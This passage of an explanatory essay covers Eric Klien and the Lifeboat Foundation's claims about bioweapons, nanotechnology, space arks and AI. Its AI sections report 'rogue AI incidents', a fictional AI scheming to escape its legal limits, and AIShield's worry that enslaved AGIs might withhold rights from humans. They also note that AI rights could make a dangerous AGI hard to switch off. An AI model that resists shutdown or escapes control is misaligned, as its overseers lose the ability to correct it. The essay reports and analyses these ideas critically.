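# Eric Klien's public claims about AI and technological risk

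## Who is Eric Klien, and what ideas about risk did he start from?

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002 and is its president. The foundation is a nonprofit organisation in Nevada that aims to protect humanity from existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Klien was concerned about dangers from technologies that were mostly theoretical at the time, including engineered viruses, machines built atom by atom, and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. He is a businessman rather than a scientist, and he has written little under his own name. His foundation has published a great deal, much of it unsigned, so anyone looking for Klien's own views has to check who wrote each page.

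### Career and the founding of the Lifeboat Foundation

From 1986 to 1991 Klien worked for Time Trend Software, which made stock analysis programs. According to *Eric Klien*, the biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he then retired on his stock market gains, moved to Las Vegas and spent 1992 on a Libertarian candidate's campaign for the state senate. The foundation traces his next venture to libertarian philosophy and his disgust with election fraud.

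That venture was the Atlantis Project, a plan for Oceania, a floating city in the Caribbean that would answer to no existing government. *Seasteading Case Studies* gives the project's own dates as February 1993 to April 1994. Accounts of why it ended differ. According to io9's *Ephemerisle Is Waterworld With a More Realistic Budget*, the project's website attributed this to lack of interest, while Atlas Obscura's *The Dream of Building Floating Cities is Dragged Down by Reality* points to technical problems and a cost estimate of one billion dollars. Both may be true, since such an expensive city would need many interested people. The drawings of Oceania inspired Wayne Gramlich, who later co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing settlements at sea.

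Klien has also been a cryonicist since 1989. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Klien served for a time on the investment advisory board of the cryonics organisation Alcor. In May 1995 he started a web hosting company, Colossus. He ran it alongside the foundation until October 2005, when he sold it to work for the foundation full time.

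Part of that work was recruiting well-known people to the advisory boards. In the same month, Klien wrote to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to offer him a seat, and Aaronson (2005) posted his refusal in *Missing the boat*. He distrusted forecasts about specific future technologies, especially the kind a science fiction writer would come up with. He doubted that anyone could tell which precautions against such unlikely events would help and which would make things worse. He also thought climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation were more pressing.

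The fullest account of why Klien started the foundation comes from its international spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, rather than from Klien. He gave it in an interview with the website Betterhumans, part of which Lifeboat Foundation (2007) posted on its blog that August. According to Van Nedervelde, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Klien realize that advances in technology let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. Van Nedervelde called this "Asymmetric Destructive Capability" and said it was accelerating exponentially. Klien had gone to meetings of a nanotechnology group at MIT in the late 1980s, so he had an idea of what might come after hijacked airliners. Van Nedervelde called the attacks "just a taste of things to come" (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007). On a podcast six months later, The Future And You (2008), he described the extreme case, a single individual who can cause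 massive destruction, as "The Unabomber on steroids".

The dates fit this account, because the foundation had a home page online by February 2002. The account explains less well why Klien's answer was a lifeboat. In Lifeboat Foundation's *The Lifeboat Conversation*, a friend recalls a chat about space colonies in the Atlantis Project's office around December 1993, which Klien later described as one of the foundation's formative moments. So he had the idea of a self-contained settlement somewhere out of reach nearly eight years before 9/11, and the attacks seem to have given him a new reason for it. An older Lifeboat Foundation biography, also titled *Eric Klien*, credits the founding to both 9/11 and "a life filled with various experiences and associations".

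### Klien's own words and his foundation's

Below, "signed statement" means words published under Klien's name or quoted from him by an interviewer. "Foundation text" means a Lifeboat Foundation page that is unsigned or credits other people. Klien runs the organisation and presumably stands behind most of what it publishes, but a foundation text is only indirect evidence of his views.

There are few signed statements by Klien. The website Space N Stuff interviewed him twice, in *The Lifeboat Foundation* (31 August 2002) and *Lifeboat Foundation* (27 February 2003). Both interviews deal mainly with Ark I, the self-sustaining space station he proposed as a refuge. In an August 2007 essay on a political blog, he called science a religion. IAmTranshuman's *Eric Klien* contains his undated, one-sentence answer to why he is a transhumanist. An article in a student newspaper, USF Oracle's *Group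 makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, also quotes him, but the quotations match the August 2002 interview almost word for word. Klien appears to have written no long essay on AI under his own name.

The foundation texts are more numerous and harder to date. The earliest is the home page that Dickey (2002) copied to the extropians' mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, on 18 February 2002. The most useful is Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ*, which has no author or date. Its writer mentions that the US government had "recently" put the genome of the 1918 flu virus on the internet, so it probably dates from late 2005 or later. It retains some of the 2002 wording, including a claim that a nanotechnology attack would cost about as much as the anthrax letters of 2001. The foundation texts also include the biographies, the blog posts, the page on AIShield (the foundation's AI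 programme) and Van Nedervelde's interview.

### What transhumanists feared around 2000

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Klien explained, "I am a transhumanist because a world with aging is unacceptable to me." Transhumanists expected much from new technology, and several of those who expected the most were also among the first to worry in detail about its risks.

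The oldest of these worries goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of products and machines atom by atom. Molecular machines called "assemblers" would put the atoms in place and could also build copies of themselves. The idea particularly mattered to cryonicists because Drexler thought that similar machines could one day repair frozen tissue. Klien's hope of revival therefore depended on the same technology that he feared could cause extinction.

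Drexler worried mainly about how fast self-copying machines could multiply. If a replicator needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy does the same, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though he added that they would run out of raw materials long before then. This suggests a disaster called grey goo, in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. According to Dickey's copy of the foundation's 2002 home page, grey goo could kill every living thing "in about two days". The foundation gave no source for the figure, which looks very much like Drexler's calculation without his proviso about raw materials. The proviso matters because real machines would have to find energy and material as they spread.

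Drexler's remedy was an active shield of defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. He did not estimate the probability of the danger, and he later thought an accident was a less serious concern. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper on safe manufacturing that he had written with Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher. In its FAQ, the Lifeboat Foundation accepted that safe designs would be rather easy to make. It remained just as worried, however, because it thought some people would build grey goo on purpose, as some write computer viruses for no gain.

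The usual argument that these developments would arrive within a lifetime came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade, so the first decade counts as 20 years of progress at the old rate, the next as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. The estimate depends on that doubling, which Kurzweil inferred from past trends, mostly in computing, and extended to technology as a whole. For someone with Klien's worry, the law also means that the means of destruction advance faster and faster along with everything else, which is the sense of "exponentially accelerating" in Van Nedervelde's account.

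Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, turned the same forecasts into a warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he thought, would require only knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves, so the harm from one person's accident or malice could multiply without further effort. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The idea is very nearly the same as Asymmetric Destructive Capability, and Joy published it seven years before Van Nedervelde's interview and more than a year before 9/11. He expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about twenty years, and thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030.

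His remedy was relinquishment, which means giving up a dangerous technology or withholding the knowledge behind it. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because companies were developing them for profit and no clear line separated commercial from military uses. He had first considered and rejected two other remedies. A shield like Drexler's could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body. Leaving Earth raised the question of who would be responsible for the people left behind, and the colonists might well take the danger with them.

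The Lifeboat Foundation later adopted those two remedies. On relinquishment it was closer to Kurzweil, who responded to Joy within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the development of these technologies was inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In its FAQ, the Lifeboat Foundation likewise calls slowing dangerous technologies down "usually not feasible". It proposes speeding up defensive technologies and reserves relinquishment for narrow cases such as the genomes of deadly viruses.

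Joy gave no odds of his own but cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who saw "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries, but Joy left out the time span. The foundation's FAQ omits it too, because whoever wrote that part copied Joy's passage almost word for word, including the question that introduces it, without crediting him. The passage is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what Klien himself believed about the odds.

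The figures on the 2002 home page, which Dickey copied along with the rest, are the foundation's own and are far more extreme. They assign 25 percent to destruction through a laboratory accident, 25 percent to a failure of anti-terrorism systems, such as a software fault in Drexler's shield, and 50 percent to terrorism. These add up to 100 percent, and no calculation is given for them. The same page includes the question of why the human race "will become extinct later this century", so the writer seems to have taken extinction for granted and divided the total among its possible causes.

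The term "existential risk" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in a March 2002 paper as a threat that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition was new, and under it a lasting world tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden disasters, and he listed badly programmed superintelligence and engineered germs separately. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential catastrophe below 25 percent. His main proposal was to change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. The foundation wrote only of extinction on its first home page, but it had adopted Bostrom's term by the time of the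 FAQ. Its policy of speeding up defences resembles half of his proposal.

One group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put AI ahead of everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000, and it took its name from the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes ours and the future can no longer be forecast from the past. The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, and above all with an AGI that could improve itself. Yudkowsky's remedy was Friendly AI, his term for an AGI designed so that its effects on humanity are good. In the design he published in 2001, friendliness is the machine's top goal and every other goal matters only as a means to it, so a machine rewriting its own code would have no reason to remove that goal.

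In August 2001, a month before the September 11 attacks, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote to the extropians' list that a species with self-sufficient space colonies would be less vulnerable to plagues and nanotechnological war. When the Lifeboat home page reached the same list the following February, he replied within hours. Yudkowsky (2002) argued that refuges in space did nothing about "the main issue", coming to terms with intelligence greater than ours. He accepted that they might let a small crew outlive military nanotechnology or an engineered virus and have a second chance. But he thought they would cost an enormous amount for a small gain in the odds of survival, and would not be a good use of money unless the world's yearly spending on reaching the singularity directly rose to around ten billion dollars. The home page listed "uncontrollable AI" between antimatter bombs and particle accelerator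 accidents.

Another subscriber objected that colonists would carry every possible disaster with them. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg disagreed. He thought that colonies and defences, as two quite different ways of avoiding total destruction, would together protect people better than a more elaborate version of either (Sandberg, 2002). But he said that nobody was buying places in a disaster refuge, and that in the scenarios he had played through, it was nearly too late to build one by the time enough people were frightened. He expected to go into nanotechnology defence himself.

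## Why did he fear bioweapons and nanotechnology, and why did he want space colonies?

Klien made his own case for leaving Earth in the first of his interviews with Space N Stuff, six months after Yudkowsky and Sandberg discussed the foundation's home page. He expected terrorists to use engineered germs within a few years. When the interviewer asked whether a colony in 2020 would be too late, he said it would be "a close call". He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that nobody can regulate every laboratory in the world and that someone might create a virus that destroys us, by accident or by design.

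In Space N Stuff's *Interview with Eric Klien, Part II* (2003), Klien argued that policing would fail. He said that two attacks in the past year had each killed or injured more than 100 people, and that the attackers were depressed people who wanted to die, not terrorists in the usual sense. He did not name the attacks, but one was probably the arson on the Daegu subway in South Korea nine days before the interview. To stop such people, he said, a war on a couple of thousand terrorist groups would have to become a war on "all six billion people on the planet". He thought that was hopeless and that technology would sooner or later give such a person the means to kill everyone, so some people had to live where the attack could not reach them.

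Klien's argument needs two claims, and his examples support only the first. They are good evidence that some people will kill strangers on their way to suicide, but no evidence that such people could make or obtain a weapon millions of times deadlier than a can of petrol. His Lifeboat Foundation was also less sure than he was that watching everyone would fail. It looked for ways to detect attacks while people were still planning them, under the name SecurityPreserver, and expected airborne computers a millimetre across to make surveillance possible everywhere. In its FAQ, it also considered a world government with absolute authority, but feared oppression and doubted that the other governments would "fade away quietly".

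### Ark I

Klien proposed a refuge called Ark I, a space station for 1,000 permanent residents and up to 500 visitors. *Ark I*, a foundation text by Dickey, Doehring and Globus, gives the fullest description but does not credit Klien. Michael Dickey, apparently the same man who had posted the home page to the extropians' list, did most of the design. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey*, he also worked full-time at a pharmaceutical company.

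The station would start out 400 kilometres above the Earth, close enough for trade and tourism, and later move further away. Its residents would live in four wheels, 250 to a wheel, while most visitors would stay in a weightless central section. Each wheel would have a radius of 150 metres and turn 2.44 times a minute, producing an acceleration at the rim of 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as gravity on Earth. Each would have its own reactor, thrusters and ecosystem, so that it could survive indefinitely without the others.

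Klien wanted to fill some of the places by lottery, with tickets costing about a dollar. A winner could bring three companions, and others could come on scholarships or pay for their places. Everyone would go through security screening. Klien said that Martha Stewart, the television host then suspected of insider trading, could still be a candidate, but a convicted murderer would have little chance. Each colony would make its own laws, and residents with access to dangerous technology would take psychological tests.

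Dickey and colleagues also recommended the station to people who want privacy. They argued that once a single person can kill billions, those billions will insist on watching that person, so it would be better to live among a couple of thousand people who trust each other. This is hard to reconcile with Klien's comment to his interviewer that a small, confined station would be safer partly because its security officers could monitor suspicious behaviour more easily.

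Klien said a station could not sustain itself without at least "the primitive beginnings" of nanotechnology, since nanomachines could stop the station from wearing out. The same machines could later clear the Earth of plague or fallout so that people could live there again. He thought developing nanotechnology would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and he planned to "let others handle the cost". The foundation would spend ten years adapting the results.

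The timing is a problem because the foundation expected advanced nanotechnology to become dangerous by 2020 or sooner, and it scheduled the first orbital colonies for about the same date. Klien was therefore counting on a period when nanotechnology would be advanced enough to maintain a space station but not yet advanced enough to destroy life on Earth. He gave no reason to expect such a period. He expected engineered germs much earlier, and the station would offer no protection against them for its first fifteen years or so.

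### Defences on Earth

The Lifeboat Foundation did not rely on space colonies alone. In its FAQ, it calls genetic engineering "already dangerous today" because a small laboratory could release a germ that kills tens of millions of people or more. With nanotechnology, it feared first that molecular manufacturing of the kind Drexler proposed could set off an arms race and a devastating war. It also feared that someone would release destructive nanomachines on purpose, which it called "red goo" and considered a greater threat than an accident.

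The foundation proposed BioShield, a $100 billion programme to speed up defences against viruses. Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Frist, then majority leader of the US Senate, backed the idea. *BioShield*, which Maurer wrote with other members of the foundation's advisory board, recommends that companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences. It also recommends that governments stockpile two reusable respirators for every citizen, and that researchers work on a universal flu vaccine and on identifying new germs within hours. *BioShield* argues that most terrorists would avoid an airborne virus, since it would spread back to their own side, but might prefer engineered bacteria or prions, misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain disease. This reasoning does not apply to the suicidal attackers Klien had in mind.

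These measures are practical, and most would also help against natural epidemics. NanoShield is much more speculative, because neither the weapon nor the defence exists. It was the foundation's version of Drexler's active shield, a worldwide network of sensors and defensive machines. The foundation admitted that the shield's owners could use it to oppress everyone else, and that a software bug or a hacker could make it destructive. In the worst case, the shield itself would become grey goo. The proposal therefore carries the kind of risk the foundation feared, because one person might be able to turn a powerful worldwide technology against everyone.

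In practice the work on NanoShield was modest. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) gave only one immediate aim, which was to pay for a study by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who had co-written the NanoShield proposal. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas asked for $30,000 to examine whether grey goo could copy itself at room temperature. His early calculations suggested that machines could build diamond structures reliably at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, unwanted reactions might put atoms in the wrong place. One such error can ruin a part, and a microscopic machine has no room for equipment to check each step, so it might never finish a copy of itself.

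That would make diamond-based goo far less of a threat. It would not prevent the arms race, because a desktop factory could refrigerate the parts where the delicate steps happen. It also would not rule out "green goo", the foundation's term for replicators built on biological principles, since bacteria copy themselves at room temperature.

Besides opposing the publication of dangerous genomes, the Lifeboat Foundation backed one other case of relinquishment, the American programme to remove weapons from the former Soviet Union. Its last resort was space colonies and sealed bunkers on Earth. The FAQ inconsistently recommends bunkers while rejecting a deep-sea colony on the grounds that grey goo could reach anything inside the biosphere, which would include a bunker. Bunkers do make sense against germs, though, and the foundation's list of programmes describes biological weapons and emerging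 diseases as probably the most immediate danger. Against these, a bunker might give much of a colony's protection without the cost of getting into orbit.

### Is a colony six million times easier to protect?

As part of its argument for space, the FAQ claims that the Earth, because of its larger population, would need security "six million times as strict" as a colony's to have the same chance of survival. The FAQ doesn't show the calculation, but the figure must come from dividing about six billion people by the 1,000 residents of Ark I.

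The reasoning can be written as a formula. Suppose each of N people independently has the same small chance p of causing extinction in a given year. The probability that humanity survives the year is then (1 − p)^N, or very nearly e^(−Np). If p is one in a billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, Np is 6 for the Earth's 6 billion people, and their chance of surviving the year is e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. For the colony of 1,000, Np is one in a million, and the chance is about 99.9999 percent. To match the colony, the Earth would have to cut each person's chance of causing extinction by a factor of six million.

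However, defences could achieve a great deal without making the Earth as safe as the colony. In the same example, a cut by a factor of 6,000 would bring the Earth's yearly risk down to 0.1 percent, or about 10 percent over a century, which is still far above the colony's figure.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applied the same formula to the lifespan of civilisations, counting only people able to make and deliver a civilisation-ending weapon. As a rough estimate of that number for biotechnology, he used the about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If only they have the one-in-a-billion chance, the Earth's yearly chance of survival rises from 0.25 percent to 99.98 percent. A colony living on advanced technology would probably have a higher share of such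 experts. If 100 of its 1,000 residents had the skills, the Earth's disadvantage would fall from a factor of six million to 1,800.

People also differ in how dangerous they are. Sotos points out that one capable person who is certain to act ends civilisation, however harmless everyone else is. Screening could keep many such people off the station, which helps Klien's case, but it would work best for the first generation, because nobody would have screened the colonists' children. It is also doubtful that attackers act independently, since they form groups and imitate one another. Their attacks therefore come in clusters, which leaves more quiet years for the same average number of attacks, so the Earth's chance of surviving any one year is better than the formula suggests.

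The least plausible assumption is that killing everyone on a space station is as hard as killing everyone on Earth. Killing six billion people would take an extraordinary weapon, but a fire or a poisoned air supply might be enough to kill 1,000 people in a sealed hull. The depressed attackers mentioned in Klien's second interview each harmed more than 100 people without an advanced weapon, and that many would be a tenth of Ark I's permanent population. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction* addresses this danger with apartments that can seal themselves and serve as temporary lifeboats, and the separate wheels would limit the damage further. But a colony also has to survive crop failures, leaks and breakdowns. If these gave it even a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting fifty years would be about 60 percent, however peaceful its residents were.

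A colony would also have to keep out attacks from Earth. Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ* argues that grey goo could not launch itself into space, though a passenger might carry some aboard. The foundation therefore wanted to search everyone before they boarded and to launch early, since searching a person is easier than searching a biosphere. It also thought colonies should be as far from Earth as possible, but Ark I would begin in low orbit with room for 500 visitors. If each stayed a week, up to 26,000 people from Earth would pass through every year. This trade would help pay for the station but weaken the isolation that was the reason for building it.

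A better argument for the ark, which doesn't depend on the six million, is that a backup can be less safe than the Earth and still reduce the risk, as long as the two are unlikely to fail together. If humanity on Earth has a 10 percent chance of extinction over a century and the colony has a 50 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 5 percent, so even a very fragile colony halves the risk. Sotos likewise treats settlements on different planets as separate civilisations, and the FAQ's writer comes close to this argument when noting that if one colony failed, the others could learn from its mistake.

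The colony would have to manage without the Earth, though. A reader told the Lifeboat Foundation about a NASA study which found that a colony needs hundreds of thousands of people to support any kind of industry. The foundation replied that the study "must have been based on out-of-date technology", and that in theory stem cells and robots would be enough, but no such robots existed. If the study was right and a colony needs, say, 300,000 people, the six million shrinks to 20,000 and the cost goes up enormously.

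### Aaronson's objections

When Aaronson declined Klien's invitation, he distrusted forecasts that included grey goo, a risk he considered small. To illustrate how a precaution might backfire, he imagined that launching an ark reveals our existence to hostile aliens. Only grey goo could destroy their warships, but humanity has already outlawed it for safety. He did not think this was likely, but said he had no idea whether it was more or less likely than the disasters Klien was planning for.

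Klien's best reply would have been that a self-sufficient ark would protect against engineered germs and nuclear war as well as grey goo, so Aaronson could be right about nanotechnology and still have a reason to want one. A reader of Aaronson's blog made part of this point within hours, writing that an ark would presumably deal with the more pressing risks too. This is a fair argument for nuclear war but a much weaker one for climate change and the loss of forests and fresh water. An ark would do nothing for the billions of people who suffer from those problems, and even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than a colony in orbit.

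Klien could also have said that the example of the aliens would count against any precaution, including the measures against climate change that Aaronson favoured, because any precaution might have bizarre consequences. If we have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, they give us no reason to act either way, and we should decide by the foreseeable benefits.

Aaronson raised a harder objection in his reply to his reader. He wrote that one also has to consider how unlikely it is that anyone could build a working ark, and he mentioned Biosphere 2 and the lack of interest in settling Antarctica permanently, which would be much easier. Biosphere 2 was a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, and its managers had to pump in oxygen when the level fell too low. The foundation instead cited Biosphere 2 as an example of how large a bunker could be. Slate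 Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) also used it as a partial model for a refuge, along with Antarctic bases, nuclear submarines and the International Space Station, but noted that they do not all match a closed lifeboat exactly. A supporter of refuges could reasonably conclude that a sealed habitat on the ground should come first.

### What happened to the forecasts

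Klien took his most urgent forecast from the telephone company British Telecommunications (BT). In August 2002 he said a BT timeline predicted that terrorists would unleash dangerous bioweapons on the public "in as little as three more years". No biological attack caused mass casualties in 2005, and none has since. Maurer and his colleagues, who updated their page after the coronavirus pandemic began, still treat such an attack as something to prepare for.

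BT's forecasters claimed less than Klien's summary suggests. In *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, Neild and Pearson (2005) included their usual caveats, wrote of the listed developments that they were "just saying they are possible", and invited readers to ask whether each was likely. Klien had used the date to argue that there was little time left, so the missed date weakens that argument, though it does not show that the danger was imaginary.

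The nanotechnology forecast was no more accurate, since by 2020 nobody had built the molecular manufacturing systems that the foundation thought might be possible by then. Joy had also expected the breakthrough around then. The foundation had only said "may", so this counts against its timing more than against the idea itself.

Klien also predicted that the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003 would lead to significantly more money for NASA, but the agency's budget grew only slowly over the next few years. He was closer when he wondered whether NASA might try something more exciting than circling the Earth, since President Bush told it in January 2004 to return to the Moon and prepare for Mars.

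His own project fell furthest short. The foundation had planned to have work on self-sustaining technologies fully under way by 2010 and to start a company by 2018 that would put the first colony into orbit. In February 2003, Klien said his team had nearly finished the design phase meant to establish the project's technical credibility. Yet Lifeboat Foundation's *Space Habitats* says only that the foundation "has begun design" on Ark I, and it lists cheaper launches and more independent artificial ecosystems among the prerequisites.

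Other builders are not close either. *What happens to Canadian science in orbit after the International Space Station* (Bamford and Boucher, 2026) reports that the International Space Station is due to retire in 2030 and that four commercial stations are competing to succeed it. One company, Vast, flew a test satellite and brought it down in February 2026. It plans to launch its first station, Haven-1, in 2027, according to collectSPACE's *You can now own an artifact from Vast's Haven space station testbed* (2026). BBC Science Focus' *The first commercial space station is nearly here* gives Haven-1's volume as 45 cubic metres, enough for four astronauts to visit for about ten days. With a ceiling of 2.5 metres, a single apartment on Ark I would have three times that volume. Haven-1 will also use open-loop life support, which consumes supplies from Earth instead of recycling them. Even design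 studies often do not aim for self-sufficiency. Space Settlement Progress' *National Space Society announces Rotating Space Settlement Design Project* describes a study of a settlement for 1,000 people, the same number as Ark I, that would not have to be self-sufficient.

Klien's worry about engineered germs has held up much better than his timetable. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users of its chatbot Claude had hidden their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes the users as scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases differ from the lone suicidal attacker Klien feared, and nobody released a germ. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's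 Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists consider the existing safeguards sufficient.

Speeding up defences now has supporters far outside transhumanist circles, but a Google DeepMind researcher warns in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) covers prevention, early detection, response and recovery, including the screening of DNA orders that BioShield called for. It also treats attribution, or tracing an attack to its source, as a deterrent, though this would hardly deter attackers who want to die. Gounder still found gaps in DNA screening in 2026. Closing them would cost far less than a space station and would protect the people who stay on Earth.

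## What have Klien and his foundation said about AI?

Nearly all the evidence on AI comes from the foundation's texts. Klien did not mention AI in either of his interviews with Space N Stuff, although both ended with an invitation to add whatever he liked. This is only weak evidence about what worried him, because the interviews were mainly about a space station and his foundation's 2002 home page had already listed "uncontrollable AI" among the dangers. His biography in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* does not discuss AI either, though it gives his favourite book as *Neuromancer*, a novel about an AI that schemes to escape its legal limits.

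### The 2035 date

In its FAQ, the Lifeboat Foundation predicts that robotics "could become dangerous as early as 2035" and calls Friendly AI the best solution. "Robotics" covers AI in general here, as it did for Joy. The FAQ gives no reason for the date, which puts AI last among the foundation's three main dangers, after genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The foundation offered a shield, bunkers and space colonies as defences against nanotechnology, but for AI it only supported another organisation's proposal. Yudkowsky's objection would have applied if the foundation had offered Ark I as the answer to AI, but it did not.

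The forecast gave 2035 as the earliest date for dangerous AI, so it fails if AI becomes dangerous sooner. In the ordinary sense of "dangerous", it already has. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, scientists asked Claude for help with pathogens and needed no robots. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, wrote in 2026 of "a series of rogue AI incidents". He also mentioned calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

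The foundation may have meant AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. If so, it is too early to judge the forecast, but 2035 looks late for an earliest date. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of this decade, and other technology leaders expect it even sooner. They have products to sell, so their dates deserve somewhat less weight. The foundation's order of dangers has held up less well than its date, because AI has advanced further than molecular nanotechnology, which still doesn't exist.

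The foundation's later statements place the singularity much sooner than its FAQ does. Lifeboat Foundation's *2023 Guardian Award* (2023), a tribute to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, described humanity as nearing the singularity. Two years later the award went to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies whether people can control AI. Lifeboat Foundation (2025) announced that "As the Singularity begins", it was time to take the idea seriously, and noted that Yampolskiy expected AI to have a major impact on society within two years. That is a far more modest and believable claim than machines passing human intelligence. On its blog the same day, Lifeboat Foundation (2025) declared that the singularity "has begun". Klien's name is on neither 2025 text.

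### Empathy, accidents and equal rights

The foundation's fullest text on AI is *Lifeboat Foundation AIShield*, by Joscha Bach, Daniel Berleant, Alexey Potapov and other members of the scientific advisory board. AIShield is the foundation's programme against unfriendly AI. It existed by February 2011, when a contributor to the foundation's blog linked to it in *Security and Complexity Issues Implicated in Strong Artificial Intelligence, an Introduction* (2011). The current text mentions Elon Musk's concern about AI, which became widely known in 2014, so at least part of it is newer than that post. Parts of the text disagree with each other, which may be because several people wrote it and added to it over the years.

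Bach and his co-authors believe that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI, and they want AGIs with empathy, "so they feel our pain and share our hopes". Yet they also call human emotions "pointless and dangerous features" in an AGI. One could reconcile these views by building in empathy and leaving out jealousy and aggression, but they propose no method for building one emotion without the others.

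They doubt that the first AGI will be friendly. They suggest that self-awareness might arise by accident when complex systems interact, for instance on the internet. This confuses self-awareness with AGI, which they define by what it can do. A machine might perform any intellectual task without being aware of itself. They also point out that hardly any AI under development is designed to be Friendly AI, which is a better reason for doubt and doesn't depend on accidents.

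The accident theory has not held up in its literal form. Today's most capable systems came from deliberate and very expensive training, and nobody has found one that assembled itself online. But training does produce tendencies that nobody chose. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) asked MIRI's president, Nate Soares, about "alien drives" that emerge in training and about systems that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted". These unintended tendencies are close to what Bach and his co-authors feared, but they arise inside the laboratory.

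They advise giving equal rights to any AGI that nobody designed to be friendly. They argue that AGIs treated as slaves will be less inclined to grant people rights once the AGIs become more capable. To avoid needless cruelty, they recommend questioning advanced AIs often for signs of self-awareness, and give the example of a sexbot that comes to feel it is a sex slave. They also favor improving conditions on factory farms, so that AGIs could learn from how humans treat less intelligent animals.

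The argument depends on an AGI treating people as they treat it. But Bach and colleagues also think it highly unlikely that designers would give an AGI human emotions, and without them it would not resent mistreatment. Self-interest would not make it reciprocate either, since it would be stronger than us and have little to gain from our goodwill. The advice makes more sense for a simulated human brain, which Bach and colleagues admit might go rogue. It could also work if an AGI copied the behaviour it saw. This seems more plausible now than it did then, because language models learn largely by imitating human text, although they also imitate what people have written about cruelty and revenge.

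Equal rights would cause other difficulties. Bach and colleagues expect robots to build more robots until there are as many as people want. If each robot had a vote, humans could soon be a small minority. A right to life would also make it hard to switch off an AGI that turned out to be dangerous. Equal rights are hard to reconcile with Bach and colleagues' description of an AGI as "ultimately a tool".

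AI welfare was a fringe subject when they wrote, but it is now publicly disputed. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status. This resembles the advice about needless cruelty but falls far short of equal rights. Torres (2026) warns in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would become an "ethical" pretext for putting human needs second.

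Bach and colleagues thought rights for AGIs would protect humans, whereas Torres thinks moral standing for AI would endanger them. They disagree partly about timing. Torres worries about what people will do with the idea while they are still in charge, and Bach and colleagues worry about what AGIs will do afterwards. Both could be right, in which case granting rights early would be harmful and refusing them for too long would be risky. A sensible policy would depend on evidence about whether the machines can suffer. AIShield's method of asking the machines has become less useful, because a model trained on human writing can produce a moving description of suffering whether or not it feels anything.

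### How a harmless goal could lead to disaster

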